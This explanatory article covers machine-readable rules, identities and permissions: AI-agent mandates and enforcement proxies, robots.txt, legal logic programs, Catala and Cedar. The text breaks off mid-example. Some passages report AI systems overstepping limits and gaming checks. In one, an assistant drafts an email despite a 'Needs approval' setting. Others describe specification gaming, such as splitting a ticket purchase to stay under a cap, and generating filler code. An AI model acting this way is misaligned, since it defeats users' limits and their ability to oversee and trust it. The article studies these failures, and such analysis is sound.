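# Machine-legible constraints: writing rules, identities and permissions that automated systems can interpret

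## What it means to write a rule, an identity or a permission for machines

A machine-legible constraint is a rule, an identity or a permission in a form that software can parse and act on without a person interpreting it. People wrote such constraints long before AI agents existed. Since 1994, website owners have posted a text file, robots.txt, listing the pages they would like automated visitors to leave alone. Administrators use permission languages to set which accounts may open which folders, and logicians have worked for decades on turning statutes into formulas that a program can evaluate. AI agents, programs that combine a language model with tools for booking, paying, sending or deleting, have created a new use for these constraints, because an agent acts for somebody and the software it deals with often cannot determine for whom, or how far the agent's authority extends.

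A program can compare a request with a written limit almost instantly, give the same answer to the same request every time, and log each decision for an auditor to read later. Two programs that read the same format can also establish what one may ask of the other, even if their owners have never met. The alternatives seem worse. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) criticizes developers for burying an agent's permissions in application code, where nobody can inspect, sign or revoke them separately. Asking the user to approve every step is also risky, since *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites earlier findings that people overwhelmed by prompts often grant more than they should.

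A rule, identity or permission encoded for machines may not mean what its writers intended, and the parties who write or read it may be able to game it. Researchers have studied both problems and have not always reached the same answers. Their evidence comes from formal proofs, published specifications, experiments in turning legal text into code, benchmark tests of AI agents, a simulated market, counts of machine-readable files on the live web, and studies of how firms, sellers and agents adapt once a machine does the reading.

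### One permission, taken apart

Suppose Ana tells an AI assistant, "You may book economy flights for me up to €500 until 30 June, and you may give my passport number only to the airline." A human travel agent could probably act on this as it stands, but a program needs each part of the permission specified separately, such as the price limit and the end date.

| Part | Booking | Passport number |
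|---|---|---|
| Who acts | the assistant | the assistant |
| On whose authority | Ana's | Ana's |
| Allowed, required or forbidden | allowed | allowed for the airline, forbidden for everyone else |
| Action | book | give |
| Object | flights | the passport number |
| Conditions | economy class, up to €500, until 30 June | the recipient is the airline |
| What follows a breach | (nothing stated) | (nothing stated) |

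Most of these rows come from the Institutional Grammar, a scheme that public policy scholars use to break laws and social norms into comparable pieces. *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) gives a rule six slots: the actor, the action, the object, the context, a word such as "may" or "must" (the "deontic"), and an "or else". A complete rule needs only the actor, the action and the context, so it is normal that Ana doesn't say what happens if the rule is broken.

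None of the six slots names the principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the actor acts, and for an agent that matters a great deal. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on authorisation for AI agents, treats delegation (the passing of authority to the agent) as a contract that fixes who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. Racioppi's format, the "mandate", is a signed file with fields for the principal, the agent, the scope of permitted actions, the surrounding conditions, the period of validity and the agent's right to pass authority on. It has no "or else", since a forbidden request doesn't go through.

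Splitting the sentence up also shows where Ana was ambiguous. The €500 could be a limit on each ticket or on all her travel. In Racioppi's format, a cap on one ticket is a constraint on a single request, while a cap on the total is a quota, which requires the software to keep a running total. "Until 30 June" could apply to the booking or the flight. A mandate that expires on 30 June stops the assistant from buying anything in July, but on its own it still allows the assistant to buy a ticket in June for a flight in August.

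The term "the airline" also needs a definition, because one company may sell the ticket and another fly the plane. A definition such as "the airline is the company that operates the flight" permits and forbids nothing. Frantz and Siddiki call this a constitutive statement, which sets up a role or a thing, and distinguish it from regulative statements, which set out duties and freedoms. A working encoding usually needs both, and a mistake in a definition can do as much damage as a mistake in a rule.

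### Grammar and meaning

A formal grammar is a finite set of rules that fixes which strings of symbols are well-formed statements of a language. Here is an invented one for permissions like Ana's, about as small as such a thing can usefully be:

```
permission = party "may" action "for" party "if" tests
tests      = test | test "and" tests
test       = field "=" value | field "<=" value
action     = "book-flight" | "send-passport-number"
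```

Words in quotation marks stand for themselves, the upright bar means "or", and *party*, *field* and *value* can each be any string without a space in it. If Ana meant €500 per ticket and 30 June as the last day for booking, her first permission comes out as:

```
assistant may book-flight for Ana if cabin = economy and price <= 500 and date <= 2027-06-30
```

A parser, the program that tests a string against a grammar, can work through this from the left. "Assistant" will do as a party, "may" is in its place, "book-flight" is one of the two actions, and so on as far as "if". Everything after that has to be a list of tests, and the second line of the grammar lets the parser peel them off one at a time. Because that line refers to itself, four lines are enough for permissions with three conditions or three hundred. The following string fails:

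```
assistant may book-flight for Ana up to 500 if cabin = economy
```

Any person understands it. The parser rejects it at "up", because the grammar has room for nothing but "if" in that position.

All of this concerns form, or syntax. "Ana may book-flight for Ana if price <= yesterday" parses, even though comparing a price with a day is meaningless. A separate set of rules, the semantics, defines what statements mean. In this toy language, each request could contain the name of the agent, an action, the person it is for, and a value for every field. A permission would cover a request if the names and the action match and every test is true. The software would allow a request if at least one permission covers it, and refuse it otherwise.

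Ana's second permission becomes "assistant may send-passport-number for Ana if recipient = airline". This text omits her word "only", but the system still enforces it because, by default, it refuses whatever no permission covers. If the default were to allow whatever no rule forbids, the same text would leave the assistant free to send the number to anyone.

Formats differ on whether to allow or refuse by default. Under Racioppi's design, a missing, expired or unverifiable mandate means refusal. Under *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the 2022 standard for robots.txt by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, a crawler (an automated program that collects web pages) may visit any page that no rule matches. The standard also sets other conventions that nobody could work out from the grammar alone. If two rules match the same page, the one with the longer path applies, and if an "allow" and a "disallow" are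 equivalent, the crawler should follow the "allow". If the server reports that there is no robots.txt file, the crawler may go anywhere on the site, but if the server is broken, the crawler must at first assume that everything is off limits.

### What a parser cannot settle

Four questions about a statement are easy to confuse: whether it is well-formed, what it means, whether it is true, and whether anything enforces it. A parser checks only whether the statement is well-formed.

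A rule can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning. If Ana mistypes the limit as "price <= 5000", the parser accepts it, and the semantics give it an exact meaning that she didn't intend. Subtler mistakes can pass in the same way. *IG Parser* (Frantz, 2025) presents software for tagging rules with the slots of the Institutional Grammar, so that "officer must fine violator" becomes "A(officer) D(must) I(fine) Bdir(violator)", with A for the actor, D for the deontic, I for the action and Bdir for the object. The program first checks things such as whether the brackets close. A bracket check would not catch a coder who swapped the tags of the officer and the violator.

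A rule can be encoded accurately and still not suit the person it applies to. Michael and Roesner give an example similar to Ana's, in which a company might block its agent, for all users, from sending passport details to any website except recognised airlines. That rule fails customers who want to share their details with a specialist travel agency, as well as those who don't want to share them with anyone.

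Whether a statement is true is a separate question. *No Attack Required* (2026), a study of "skills" (packages of instructions and tools that extend an agent), describes a payment-processing skill that came with the rule "never collect sensitive PII" (personal data), but its own sign-up interface required a contact name, an email address and a phone number. Ana's permission is not a report of fact in the same sense, but it does include the factual claim that Ana granted it, which could be false because somebody else could have typed the same string.

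And a statement can be well-formed, correctly understood and genuine, and sit in a file that no program ever opens.

A rule can also fail at one stage and succeed at a later one. A gate can enforce the mistaken €5,000 limit flawlessly, and a language model can comply with "keep it under five hundred, please", which the grammar above cannot accept. Formal notation is still useful because rules in ordinary language are harder to check. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, and six of them accept ordinary language, which saves users from learning a notation. Twelve of the 21 were designed to spare users effort. Of those twelve, five also emphasise deterministic enforcement, where the same request always gets the same answer, and two have a formal specification of the policy, but none has both. By the summer of 2026, the research had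 not yet combined convenience and precision with reliable enforcement.

### Declarations and enforcement points

A declaration is a machine-readable statement that a party makes about itself or its wishes, and nothing forces anyone to make it true or to obey it. Robots.txt is the standard example. It has a formal grammar and careful matching rules, but Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" those rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler also chooses the name it uses to look up which rules apply to it. Listing a private folder in the file reveals its location to anyone who reads the file, so Koster and colleagues recommend a real access control, such as a login, for anything that needs one.

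An enforcement point is software that checks an action against a rule before the action takes effect. In one definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a *policy enforcement point* leaves the decision to a separate component, the policy decision point. The enforcement point, which handles every request, can then stay very simple.

Racioppi builds on this split. The agent connects to a proxy, an intermediary that looks to it like the booking service, and the real service accepts connections only from the proxy. The proxy checks each request without using a language model. If Ana's assistant tries to buy a ticket for €520, the proxy compares the price with the €500 limit and blocks the request. A mandate can also mark an action for confirmation, in which case the proxy holds the request until a person has reviewed it.

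The same design applies when an assistant hands the booking to a second agent. Any mandate the assistant passes on can only be narrower than its own, so a limit of €400 is valid and a limit of €600 is void. A step that needed Ana's confirmation still needs it after any handoff. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, also concludes that delegation requires a scope that others can verify and rules for maintaining that scope as the work changes. As of August 2026, Mandato was still being built and had targets for its speed and the completeness of its logs, but no measurements of either.

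In commercial products, it can be hard to tell whether a rule is enforced or the model is only asked to follow it. Michael and Roesner tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026. The products mostly either asked the user to approve actions one by one or left the judgment to an AI reviewer. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was labelled "Needs approval". When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt, so the label did not guarantee that the user would be asked. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) similarly found that the rules files programmers leave for coding agents acted as advice, while a gate in front of the service controlled which requests got through.

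### Signatures and credentials

An enforcement point is of little use if anyone can submit a permission in Ana's name. The usual remedy is a digital signature. Ana's software holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key and the exact text of the permission to compute a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If someone changes 500 to 900, the check fails. Chen, Moody and colleagues write in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US federal standard, that the recipient can detect alterations, confirm who signed, and show the signature to a third party as evidence, so Ana cannot easily deny signing.

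A credential applies the technique to statements about somebody. For example, an aviation authority signs a statement that a company is a licensed airline. The company keeps the credential and presents it to Ana's assistant, which can check the signature without asking the authority to vouch for the company again. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the web standard for such documents, distinguishes verification, which establishes that the credential is authentic and current, from validation, in which the recipient judges whether the issuer's claim is good enough for the purpose at hand. The standard leaves the method of validation to the recipient. An authentic credential can contain a false claim if the authority was careless or deceived.

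### Four ways to game an encoding

Gaming a rule means satisfying or exploiting its encoding while defeating the rule's purpose. At least four kinds of gaming are possible on Ana's trip.

A ticket reseller publishes a manifest, a structured file describing the company, that lists its business as "airline". The file parses and the test "recipient = airline" returns true, so Ana's passport number goes to a company she meant to exclude. This is a *false declaration*. A credential from the aviation authority would help, to the extent that the authority does its job.

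The real airline posts a file to ask crawlers not to copy its fare pages, and a price-comparison company reads the file and copies them anyway. The declaration is accurate, and the company is at fault for ignoring it. This is *disregard of another's declaration*. Better wording would not help the airline, which would need to block the crawler or take the company to court.

The assistant has to book a journey that costs €900, so it buys the two legs as separate tickets at €450 each, and every check passes. This is *literal compliance that defeats the purpose*, which machine-learning researchers call specification gaming, and people do it as readily as software does. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes a course in which student projects had a target of 100,000 lines of code. Some students had AI agents produce filler. Without the filler, the class's total fell from 781,000 lines to about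 380,000, and only one project still reached the target. The teachers could detect the filler because they had also required a complete record of the work. From the line count alone, they would have concluded that the projects were going very well.

AI models also game specifications without being prompted to. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them outside coding, in which a model could score highly by taking actions the designers had not intended. Every model they tested did so at non-negligible rates in most of the settings. Training the models to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, raised the rate substantially. Countermeasures applied at the time of use lowered the rate but did not eliminate the behaviour. An enforcement point does not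 solve the problem, because the rule allows the action. Racioppi concedes that the constraints in a mandate bound "authority, not judgment".

In the last case, an airline notices that assistants choose its flights more often when the listing includes the words "well suited to economy travellers on a budget", and adds them to every listing without changing the flights. The phrase is arguably true, the airline has broken no rule, and the fare is within Ana's limit. This is *wording tuned to the automated reader*, and it is the hardest of the four to condemn, since sellers have always written for whoever does the choosing. It is also hard to catch, because the listing would pass a parser, a signature check and a gate. The loss, if there is one, falls on Ana, who wanted her assistant to choose flights by price and hours, not by how the listings describe them.

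## Formal analysis of laws and institutions written as logic

Statutes contain the same kinds of ambiguity as Ana's travel permission, and lawyers argued about them long before anyone tried to encode a statute for a computer. In 1957 the American legal scholar Layman Allen proposed that drafters use symbolic logic to find the ambiguities before lawyers had to argue about them. Many come from small joining words such as "unless". "The shop must refund the price unless the customer has used the goods" requires a refund for unused goods. Most readers assume that it also lets the shop refuse a refund for used ones, but strictly the sentence leaves that case open, so a drafter who means both has to write both.

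Once the joining words have fixed meanings, anyone can compare two provisions by going through the possible cases. Suppose one draft reads "a resident who is not exempt must pay" and another reads "every resident must pay, be exempt, or both". A person is resident or not, exempt or not, and has paid or not, which makes eight combinations. Both drafts rule out only the resident who is not exempt and has not paid, so they are equivalent. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) recount in *Catala* that Allen proved two sections of the US tax code equivalent by working out such a truth table by hand. But Allen also wrote that gap-filling by the courts "cannot and should not be entirely eliminated".

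Twenty years later Thorne McCarty described TAXMAN, a program that took the facts of a corporate reorganisation and worked out whether they met the US tax code's definitions of a tax-free one. These definitions depend largely on facts that can be checked, such as who owns how much of which company after an exchange of shares. Taxpayers also often try to game them. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer had set up a company, passed shares through it and dissolved it within days, matching the statutory definition step by step. The US Supreme Court refused the tax advantage because the transaction had no business purpose. McCarty acknowledged that TAXMAN could not represent doctrines that judges had added to the statute, such as this business-purpose requirement.

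### The British Nationality Act as a program

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) avoided that difficulty in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* by choosing a statute so new that it had no case law when they first encoded it in the summer of 1983. The British Nationality Act 1981 also suited them because it consists mostly of definitions. British citizenship depends largely on concrete facts, such as where and when a person was born and who their parents were.

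Under section 1(1), being born in the UK once the Act is in force makes a child a citizen, provided that one parent is then a citizen or settled in the country. Prolog is a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules, and in its style the provision comes out roughly like this:

```
citizen(X) if
    born_in_uk(X, Day) and
    Day >= 1983-01-01 and
    parent(P, X) and
    citizen_or_settled(P, Day)
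```

X, P and Day are variables, which can stand for any person or date. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program substitutes Peter for X and tries to establish the four conditions. Some of these have rules of their own (P is a parent of X if P is the mother, or if P is the father), so the program replaces each defined term with its definition until only undefined terms remain, and then asks the user about those. A few undefined terms, such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse", are vague. The team let the program assume that these were satisfied and add them to the answer as a proviso, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character".

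The first version of the rule did not account for other parts of the Act. Section 1(3) gives some children a right to register as citizens, but only if they are not already citizens under the earlier subsections, so the program had to record when a person became a citizen and under which section. A later section makes a man the "father" only of his legitimate children, and another allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry. The team therefore had to change "P is a parent of X" to "P is a parent of X on a given date" and revise every rule that mentioned parents.

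They also had to settle a few points that Parliament had left open. The Act makes certain abandoned babies citizens but does not give the date when they become citizens. The wording suggests the moment of birth, which nobody may know, so the program used the day someone found the baby. Sergot and colleagues encountered fewer such gaps than they had expected, and could usually tell which reading the drafters intended. That is encouraging, but they had picked the Act partly because it was unusually self-contained, and they tested the program on only a limited number of real and hypothetical people.

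### What "not" means to a program

Basic Prolog cannot directly prove that something is false. It treats "not A" as true when it has tried every rule and fact for A and failed to prove A. Logicians call this negation as failure.

Treating a claim as false when the program cannot prove it works well for abandoned babies. Section 1(2) treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The program concludes that the baby is a citizen if it can show neither that the birth took place elsewhere nor that the parents failed to qualify. If someone later finds a foreign birth certificate and adds that fact, the program no longer reaches that conclusion. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Reasoning that allows this is called nonmonotonic, and lawyers use it all the time.

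Elsewhere the same convention produces mistakes. If the program contains only the rule about birth and the user asks about a woman who became a citizen by naturalisation, the program fails to prove that she is a citizen and reports that she is not one. It would do the same for a man whose birth record burned in a fire. *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, by Kowalski, a member of the original team, describes the general problem. The programmer writes down some ways of becoming a citizen, and negation as failure adds that there are no others, whether or not anybody meant that. The refund rule was missing the same kind of statement, but here the software supplies it.

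Sometimes the lawmaker did intend a list to be complete. Section 37(4) of the Act rules out any route to the listed forms of citizenship except those in the Act itself. Kowalski proposed requiring an explicit declaration of this kind before the program may treat a list as complete. The default refusal that protects Ana's passport number relies on the same convention, since the software treats a permission it cannot find as one that Ana never gave. The convention is cautious there, because a mistake means that she has to make a phone call or misses a flight. It is reckless in decisions about nationality, where a mistake can take away somebody's right to live in a country.

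Prohibitions are even harder to encode. Section 40 lets the Secretary of State deprive people of citizenship, but subsection (5) forbids this unless the minister is satisfied that keeping the person as a citizen would not be conducive to the public good. A programmer might reasonably write the prohibition as "if the minister has deprived someone of citizenship, the minister is satisfied about the public good". As a logical statement, this excludes exactly the right combination of facts. But if a program uses it as a rule, then once a user reports a deprivation, the program infers that the minister must have been satisfied instead of checking. Kowalski's remedy was to add the minister's finding as a condition to every rule that grants the power.

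### Exceptions that collide

The drawback of Kowalski's method is that the code stops looking like the statute. Legislators tend to state a general rule first and put the exceptions in later paragraphs, but Kowalski's transformation moves each exception into the rule it limits. Anyone checking the code against the Act, or updating it after an amendment, then has to work out which part of the Act each piece of code came from.

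Merigoux and colleagues designed the programming language Catala so that rules and their exceptions can be written separately. Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts up to $250,000 of profit from selling one's main home. A later paragraph raises the cap to $500,000 for married couples who file a joint return and meet certain conditions. A Catala programmer writes the first cap as a definition and the second as an exception to it, placing each next to the paragraph it encodes. Formally, this becomes a term of the form ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- v⟩, where the e's are exceptions, c is the condition of the general rule and v is its value. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, its value is the answer. If none applies, the answer is v if c is true. If two or more apply, the program stops with an error.

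An invented museum makes the error easier to see:

```
ticket price = €20
    exception: €12 if the visitor is a student
    exception: €10 if the visitor is 65 or over
```

| Visitor | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| aged 40, not a student | none | €20 |
| aged 20, student | student | €12 |
| aged 70, not a student | age | €10 |
| aged 70, student | student, age | conflict, no price |

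A conventional program that checked for students first would charge the 70-year-old student €12, and one that checked ages first would charge €10. Either way, the programmer would have set the museum's policy by accident. The Catala program returns no price, so somebody has to ask the museum which one it wants. If the museum prefers the lower price, the programmer marks the age rule as an exception to the student rule. Catala evaluates the innermost exceptions first, so everyone aged 65 or over pays €10.

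The conflict appears only when the program runs on a visitor who meets both conditions. Catala accepts the faulty text when the programmer submits it, and the error could go unnoticed for years if the museum has few elderly students. A successful run on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that the rules are consistent.

Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to encode the French family benefits, which are set out in 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. Their results matched those of the state's online simulator on a set of test cases. But when they read the simulator's source code, they found that it omitted a special rule on the income cap for one-child families in overseas territories. The maintainers corrected it. The team also used a proof assistant to prove that the most delicate step in translating Catala into ordinary code preserves its meaning.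 That proof starts from an intermediate form that the software has already generated from the Catala text. No proof can cover the step from the statute to Catala, because the statute has no formal semantics, so people have to check that step by reading.

### Rules, norms and "or else"

Nationality and tax provisions mostly define a status or an amount, while other rules direct what people do. The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published a scheme for analysing these directives in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995). The six-slot scheme of Frantz and Siddiki is based on it. The original has five components, and a rule from an imaginary irrigation association contains them all: "Members must clean their stretch of the canal before 1 May, or else pay a fine of €50."

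| Component | In this rule |
|---|---|
| Attributes (who) | members of the association |
| Deontic | must |
| Aim | clean their stretch of the canal |
| Conditions | before 1 May |
| Or else | pay a fine of €50 |

Crawford and Ostrom count the statement as a rule only if it includes both "must" and the fine. Without the fine, it is a norm, because members must clean the canal but nobody has fixed a penalty for those who don't. Without "must" as well, it is a shared strategy, a description of what members generally do and expect of each other.

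On Crawford and Ostrom's account, a threat counts as an "or else" only if the group decided on the sanction collectively and further rules or norms give somebody the job of watching for breaches and imposing it. "Or else the neighbours will be annoyed" doesn't qualify, because nobody decided on the annoyance or has the job of imposing it. An encoder who records a sanction therefore has to account for other rules too. If the treasurer must collect the fine, the encoder also needs to know what happens to a treasurer who doesn't, and the chain usually ends in a norm backed only by the members' expectations. A parser can confirm that the fifth slot contains text, but it can't confirm that the association has a treasurer.

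### Institutions for software agents

Well before software agents contained language models, computer scientists used the idea of an institution to organise programs that different people had written for different purposes. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, gives a full formal specification of an "electronic institution", with a Spanish fish market as the main example. Agents take on roles, such as buyer or seller, and meet in "scenes", such as registration, the auction and payment. Each scene has a protocol that fixes which messages each role may send and when. Agents can move between scenes only along permitted routes, so a buyer cannot reach the auction without registering. In an English auction, the software accepts a bid only if it is higher than the previous one. When a buyer wins a box of fish, the software deducts the bid from their credit.

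None of this requires knowing how John's agent works or what its goals are, because the platform filters messages and an inadmissible message has no effect on the market. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, calls this "regimenting" behaviour, as opposed to regulating it, where an agent can break a rule but faces a penalty if it does. The irrigation association regulates behaviour, while the fish market and Racioppi's proxy regiment it and so need no "or else" for a forbidden message.

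The certainty covers only what happens on the platform. If two buyers agree by telephone not to bid against each other, every message they send to the auction is admissible and the seller still loses money. A designer could add rules against suspicious bidding patterns, but those would have to work by detection and penalty, since no single message in the pattern is forbidden.

Whoever writes the rules of such an institution may also need constraining. King, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions*, model this in tiers, in which one institution imposes duties on agents and another limits the duties that the first may impose. In their example, a company wants photographs of weather damage from people with mobile phones. Its contract obliges a participant, when asked, to reveal their location before leaving the area:

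```
obl(give_location, leave_area)
```

The first term is the required act and the second is the deadline. The participant has a policy of their own about which contracts are acceptable. While they are somewhere sensitive, a contract must not impose that obligation:

```
pro(obl(give_location, leave_area), leave_area)
```

This is a prohibition on an obligation. Suppose the participant walks into a clinic and the company asks for their location. The contract then creates a duty to answer, and the software records a breach of the policy before the participant has replied or refused. The contract is at fault, and the participant can reject it in advance by running the model on a plausible sequence of events.

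King's thesis applies the approach to real law. In 2006 the European Union issued a directive that required member states to make telecoms companies keep records of communications for 6 to 24 months, and the United Kingdom implemented it in 2009. Software can easily check whether a national retention period falls within that range. In 2014 the European Court of Justice annulled the directive itself for violating the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private and family life. To reproduce that result, the model needs a "counts-as" rule that connects the concrete act to the abstract right, such as "storing these records counts as interfering with private life". The non-compliance follows mechanically from that rule, but the parties were disputing whether to accept such a rule. King acknowledges that a lawmaker can predict a court's judgment this way only if both work from the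 same rules, including unwritten ones about how to interpret concepts.

### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unsettled whether it covers roller skates or a toy car, and no drafter could list every object someone might bring. Hart called this the open texture of legal language. An encoding of the rule in logic has to return an answer, so its author must either define "vehicle" or leave the question to whoever supplies the input.

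Laurence Diver, a legal scholar, sees that loss as the main objection to code-driven law. Diver argues in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that a written rule has no effect until somebody reads it and decides what it requires in the case at hand. In that interval, an official can notice that the obvious reading is absurd, the person affected can argue for another one, and a court can settle the matter and give reasons. Code that runs automatically removes the interval, because whoever wrote it chose an interpretation in advance for people whose circumstances they had never seen. Those people may not realise that there was anything to interpret. Diver adds that, because the people who write such code often work for the executive, a power that belongs to the courts passes to a government office.

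Diver's most concrete evidence comes from the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity that examined the software for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. The charity found that the system sometimes departed from the legislation and left officials little room for workarounds, such as accepting a claim early when fairness called for it. The charity did not think computerisation made this inevitable, and more careful design could have avoided some of the problems. The case therefore shows the harm a bad encoding can do when officials can't easily override it, which is narrower than the claim that encoding itself closes off interpretation.

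Sergot and colleagues had a partial answer in 1986, since their program left the user to decide who is of good character. This works for terms that the encoder recognises as vague, and in the Nationality Act those come at the bottom of the definitions, where they can be put to the user as questions. It doesn't help where the encoder doesn't notice a choice, or has to make one to get the program running, as with the abandoned baby's date of citizenship. Kowalski also concluded that no rule of the "A if B" form could capture the meaning of section 44(3), which keeps interpretation open by preserving the courts' jurisdiction over people's rights under the Act.

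Software checks whether lorry and bus drivers comply with European rules on rest periods, using driving times recorded by devices in their vehicles. Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues (2018), in *When logic lays down the law*, found that the regulation defines a week as running from Monday to Sunday but in places needs the word to mean any period of seven days. The regulation also requires drivers to make up for a shortened weekly rest before the end of the third week afterwards but sets no earliest date, so read literally, a long rest taken three years before would count. The programmers who wrote the checking software had to settle these points, which legislators had not deliberately left for judges to decide, and their choices affected which violations drivers saw on screen.

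Jespersen and colleagues conclude from this that laws meant for automatic enforcement should be as precise as mathematics, and they consider making the algorithm itself the official law. They had a stake in this, because a company that develops legal software for road transport funded their project. Diver takes the opposite view, that an encoding should never have legal effect. The two positions conflict less than they seem, because Jespersen and colleagues confine theirs to quantitative rules in narrow fields and accept that most verdicts need discretion. Vagueness in rules on hours of rest mainly moves the decision from the legislature to a contractor. But a precise definition of "good character" or "private life" would stop the people affected from arguing about what the term means, which they are entitled to do.

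### Rules as Code

Since the late 2010s several governments have experimented with writing legislation and code side by side, an approach called Rules as Code. Supporters answer the objection by arguing that if drafters, policy officials and programmers encode a rule while it is still a draft, they will find ambiguities that would otherwise emerge in software or in court. The people with authority to resolve those ambiguities are then present, and they can also choose to leave a term vague. Allen had already made much the same case. In January 1984, officials who had helped to draft the Nationality Act made it too when they saw Sergot and colleagues' program.

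New Zealand's Better Rules for Government project tried this with mixed teams and reported that they could put a policy into effect faster and change it more easily. According to Diver, the project also accepted that some rules are unsuitable for machines, and one of its experiments covered only one part of one statute. Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter whom Diver quotes, wants a more limited use of the method, in which software highlights the logical structure of a draft so that drafters can catch inconsistencies early, but makes no decisions. Diver largely accepts this use because the result is still ordinary text that a court can interpret.

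The New Zealand team found it hard to encode policies that weren't designed for encoding, and Diver's remaining worry is that officials might respond by favouring policies that are easy to encode. Denmark has already told its lawmakers to prefer simple rules and unambiguous terms so that agencies can process more cases automatically. On the main question, whether drafting in parallel produces clearer law, the evidence is a collection of examples. The abandoned baby, the missing start date in the drivers' rules and the French benefits error show that encoding finds real defects, but not how many it misses or how many a second careful lawyer would have found for the same money.

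A good deal of what governments call machine-readable law is not executable in any case. Akoma Ntoso, whose name means "linked hearts" in the Akan language of West Africa, is a standard for marking up the structure of legal documents. It began as a United Nations project for African parliaments in 2004 and became an international standard in 2018. In simplified form, a park by-law would look like this:

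```
<section eId="sec_4">
  <num>4</num>
  <content>Dogs must be on a lead in the park.</content>
</section>
```

With these tags a program can find section 4, link to it from another by-law, or show the version that was in force on a given day. It cannot tell whether anyone has broken the rule, because the sentence inside the tags is still just text. An executable version would be closer to this:

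```
breach(Dog) if in_park(Dog) and not on_lead(Dog)
```

Once the rule is written as logic, a program can decide whether a dog breaks it, but the verdict depends on choices made by whoever wrote the logic. Here, a dog asleep in its owner's arms without a lead is in breach. So is any dog whose lead hasn't been recorded, because negation as failure treats a statement as false if the program can't prove it.

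Diver sees little risk in the tags as long as they cover only structure, although a wrong date of entry into force could mislead people who rely on it. Executable rules are riskier, and some are in daily use. The Dutch tax authority calculates liabilities with RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch in which every rule has a result and a condition. The authority intends each rule to have only one possible reading. The text of the statute remains the law, and the code is the authority's interpretation of it. A "digital-first" legislature would instead enact the code and generate the text from it. Diver treats this idea as an extreme that most supporters of Rules as Code do not share.

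## Formal analysis of permission languages

Companies that write permissions for their own software have an easier task than legislatures. They choose their own vocabulary, can correct a bad rule quickly, and rarely need to leave a term for a judge to interpret. Designers of policy languages (formal languages for stating who may do what to which resource under which conditions) have used this freedom to give every statement an exact meaning. For a few of these languages, software can prove how a set of rules will treat every possible request. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of tests, though it doesn't cover several things that users of AI agents care about.

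### From XACML to Cedar

Many programmers still write permission checks directly into an application's code, the practice that Racioppi objects to in AI agents. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily this leads to mistakes, using an imaginary to-do-list application in which one function runs four nested tests to decide who may see a list. Leaving out a single "not" could show people each other's lists. With a policy language, programmers write the rules in a separate file, and the application sends each request to an engine for a decision, much as NIST's enforcement point sends requests to its decision point.

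XACML was an early attempt to give such files a common format. The standards body OASIS approved the first version in 2003 and *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* in 2013. XACML has to handle rules that conflict, often because different people wrote them. Suppose a hospital lets doctors read patient records but denies staff access to the records of relatives, and a doctor requests her brother's file. Policy writers choose a "combining algorithm" to resolve such conflicts. Under "deny-overrides" the engine denies access, under "permit-overrides" it allows it, and under "first-applicable" the result depends on which rule comes first. A reader therefore needs to know which algorithm governs a rule to tell what the rule does. The draft of *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* replaces the separate algorithms for rules and for policies with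 a single collection.

Data owners may want to control how their data is used as well as who can access it. A photo agency, for example, might let a newspaper download a picture but allow it to print the picture only once, with a credit, and never in an advertisement. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a recommendation of the web standards body W3C, provides a vocabulary for such terms. De Vos, Fornara and colleagues note in *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, the report of a 2025 seminar, that ODRL has no formal semantics. Two programs could therefore parse the same ODRL file but interpret its permissions differently. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, asks in *Machine-readable governance* (September 2026) whether static rules still suit AI agents, which may reuse data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. The institute has started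 testing ODRL and similar vocabularies on realistic cases.

Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent, lets policy authors define whatever concepts they need, so one engine can check very different kinds of rules. Even "allow" is a name the author picks, with no built-in meaning. Cutler and colleagues list the drawbacks of this flexibility. Readers have to work out each author's conventions, and a small change to a policy can slow it down unexpectedly. Rego also builds on Datalog, a relative of Prolog, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they always give the same answers.

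Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed Cedar, an open-source permission language, so that software could analyze its policies. The designers fixed the meanings of "permit" and "forbid", provided only one way to combine rules, and left out features that would prevent this analysis.

### Ana's permission in Cedar

A Cedar request has four parts: a principal, an action, a resource and a context. In Cedar, the principal is whoever makes the request, here Ana's assistant. Ana is the principal in the other sense, because the assistant acts on her authority, so the request has to name her separately. The context is a good place to do that, since it holds any further facts about the request, such as the time.

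The developer starts with a schema, which lists the types of things the rules can mention and the facts that come with each action:

```
entity User;
entity Agent;
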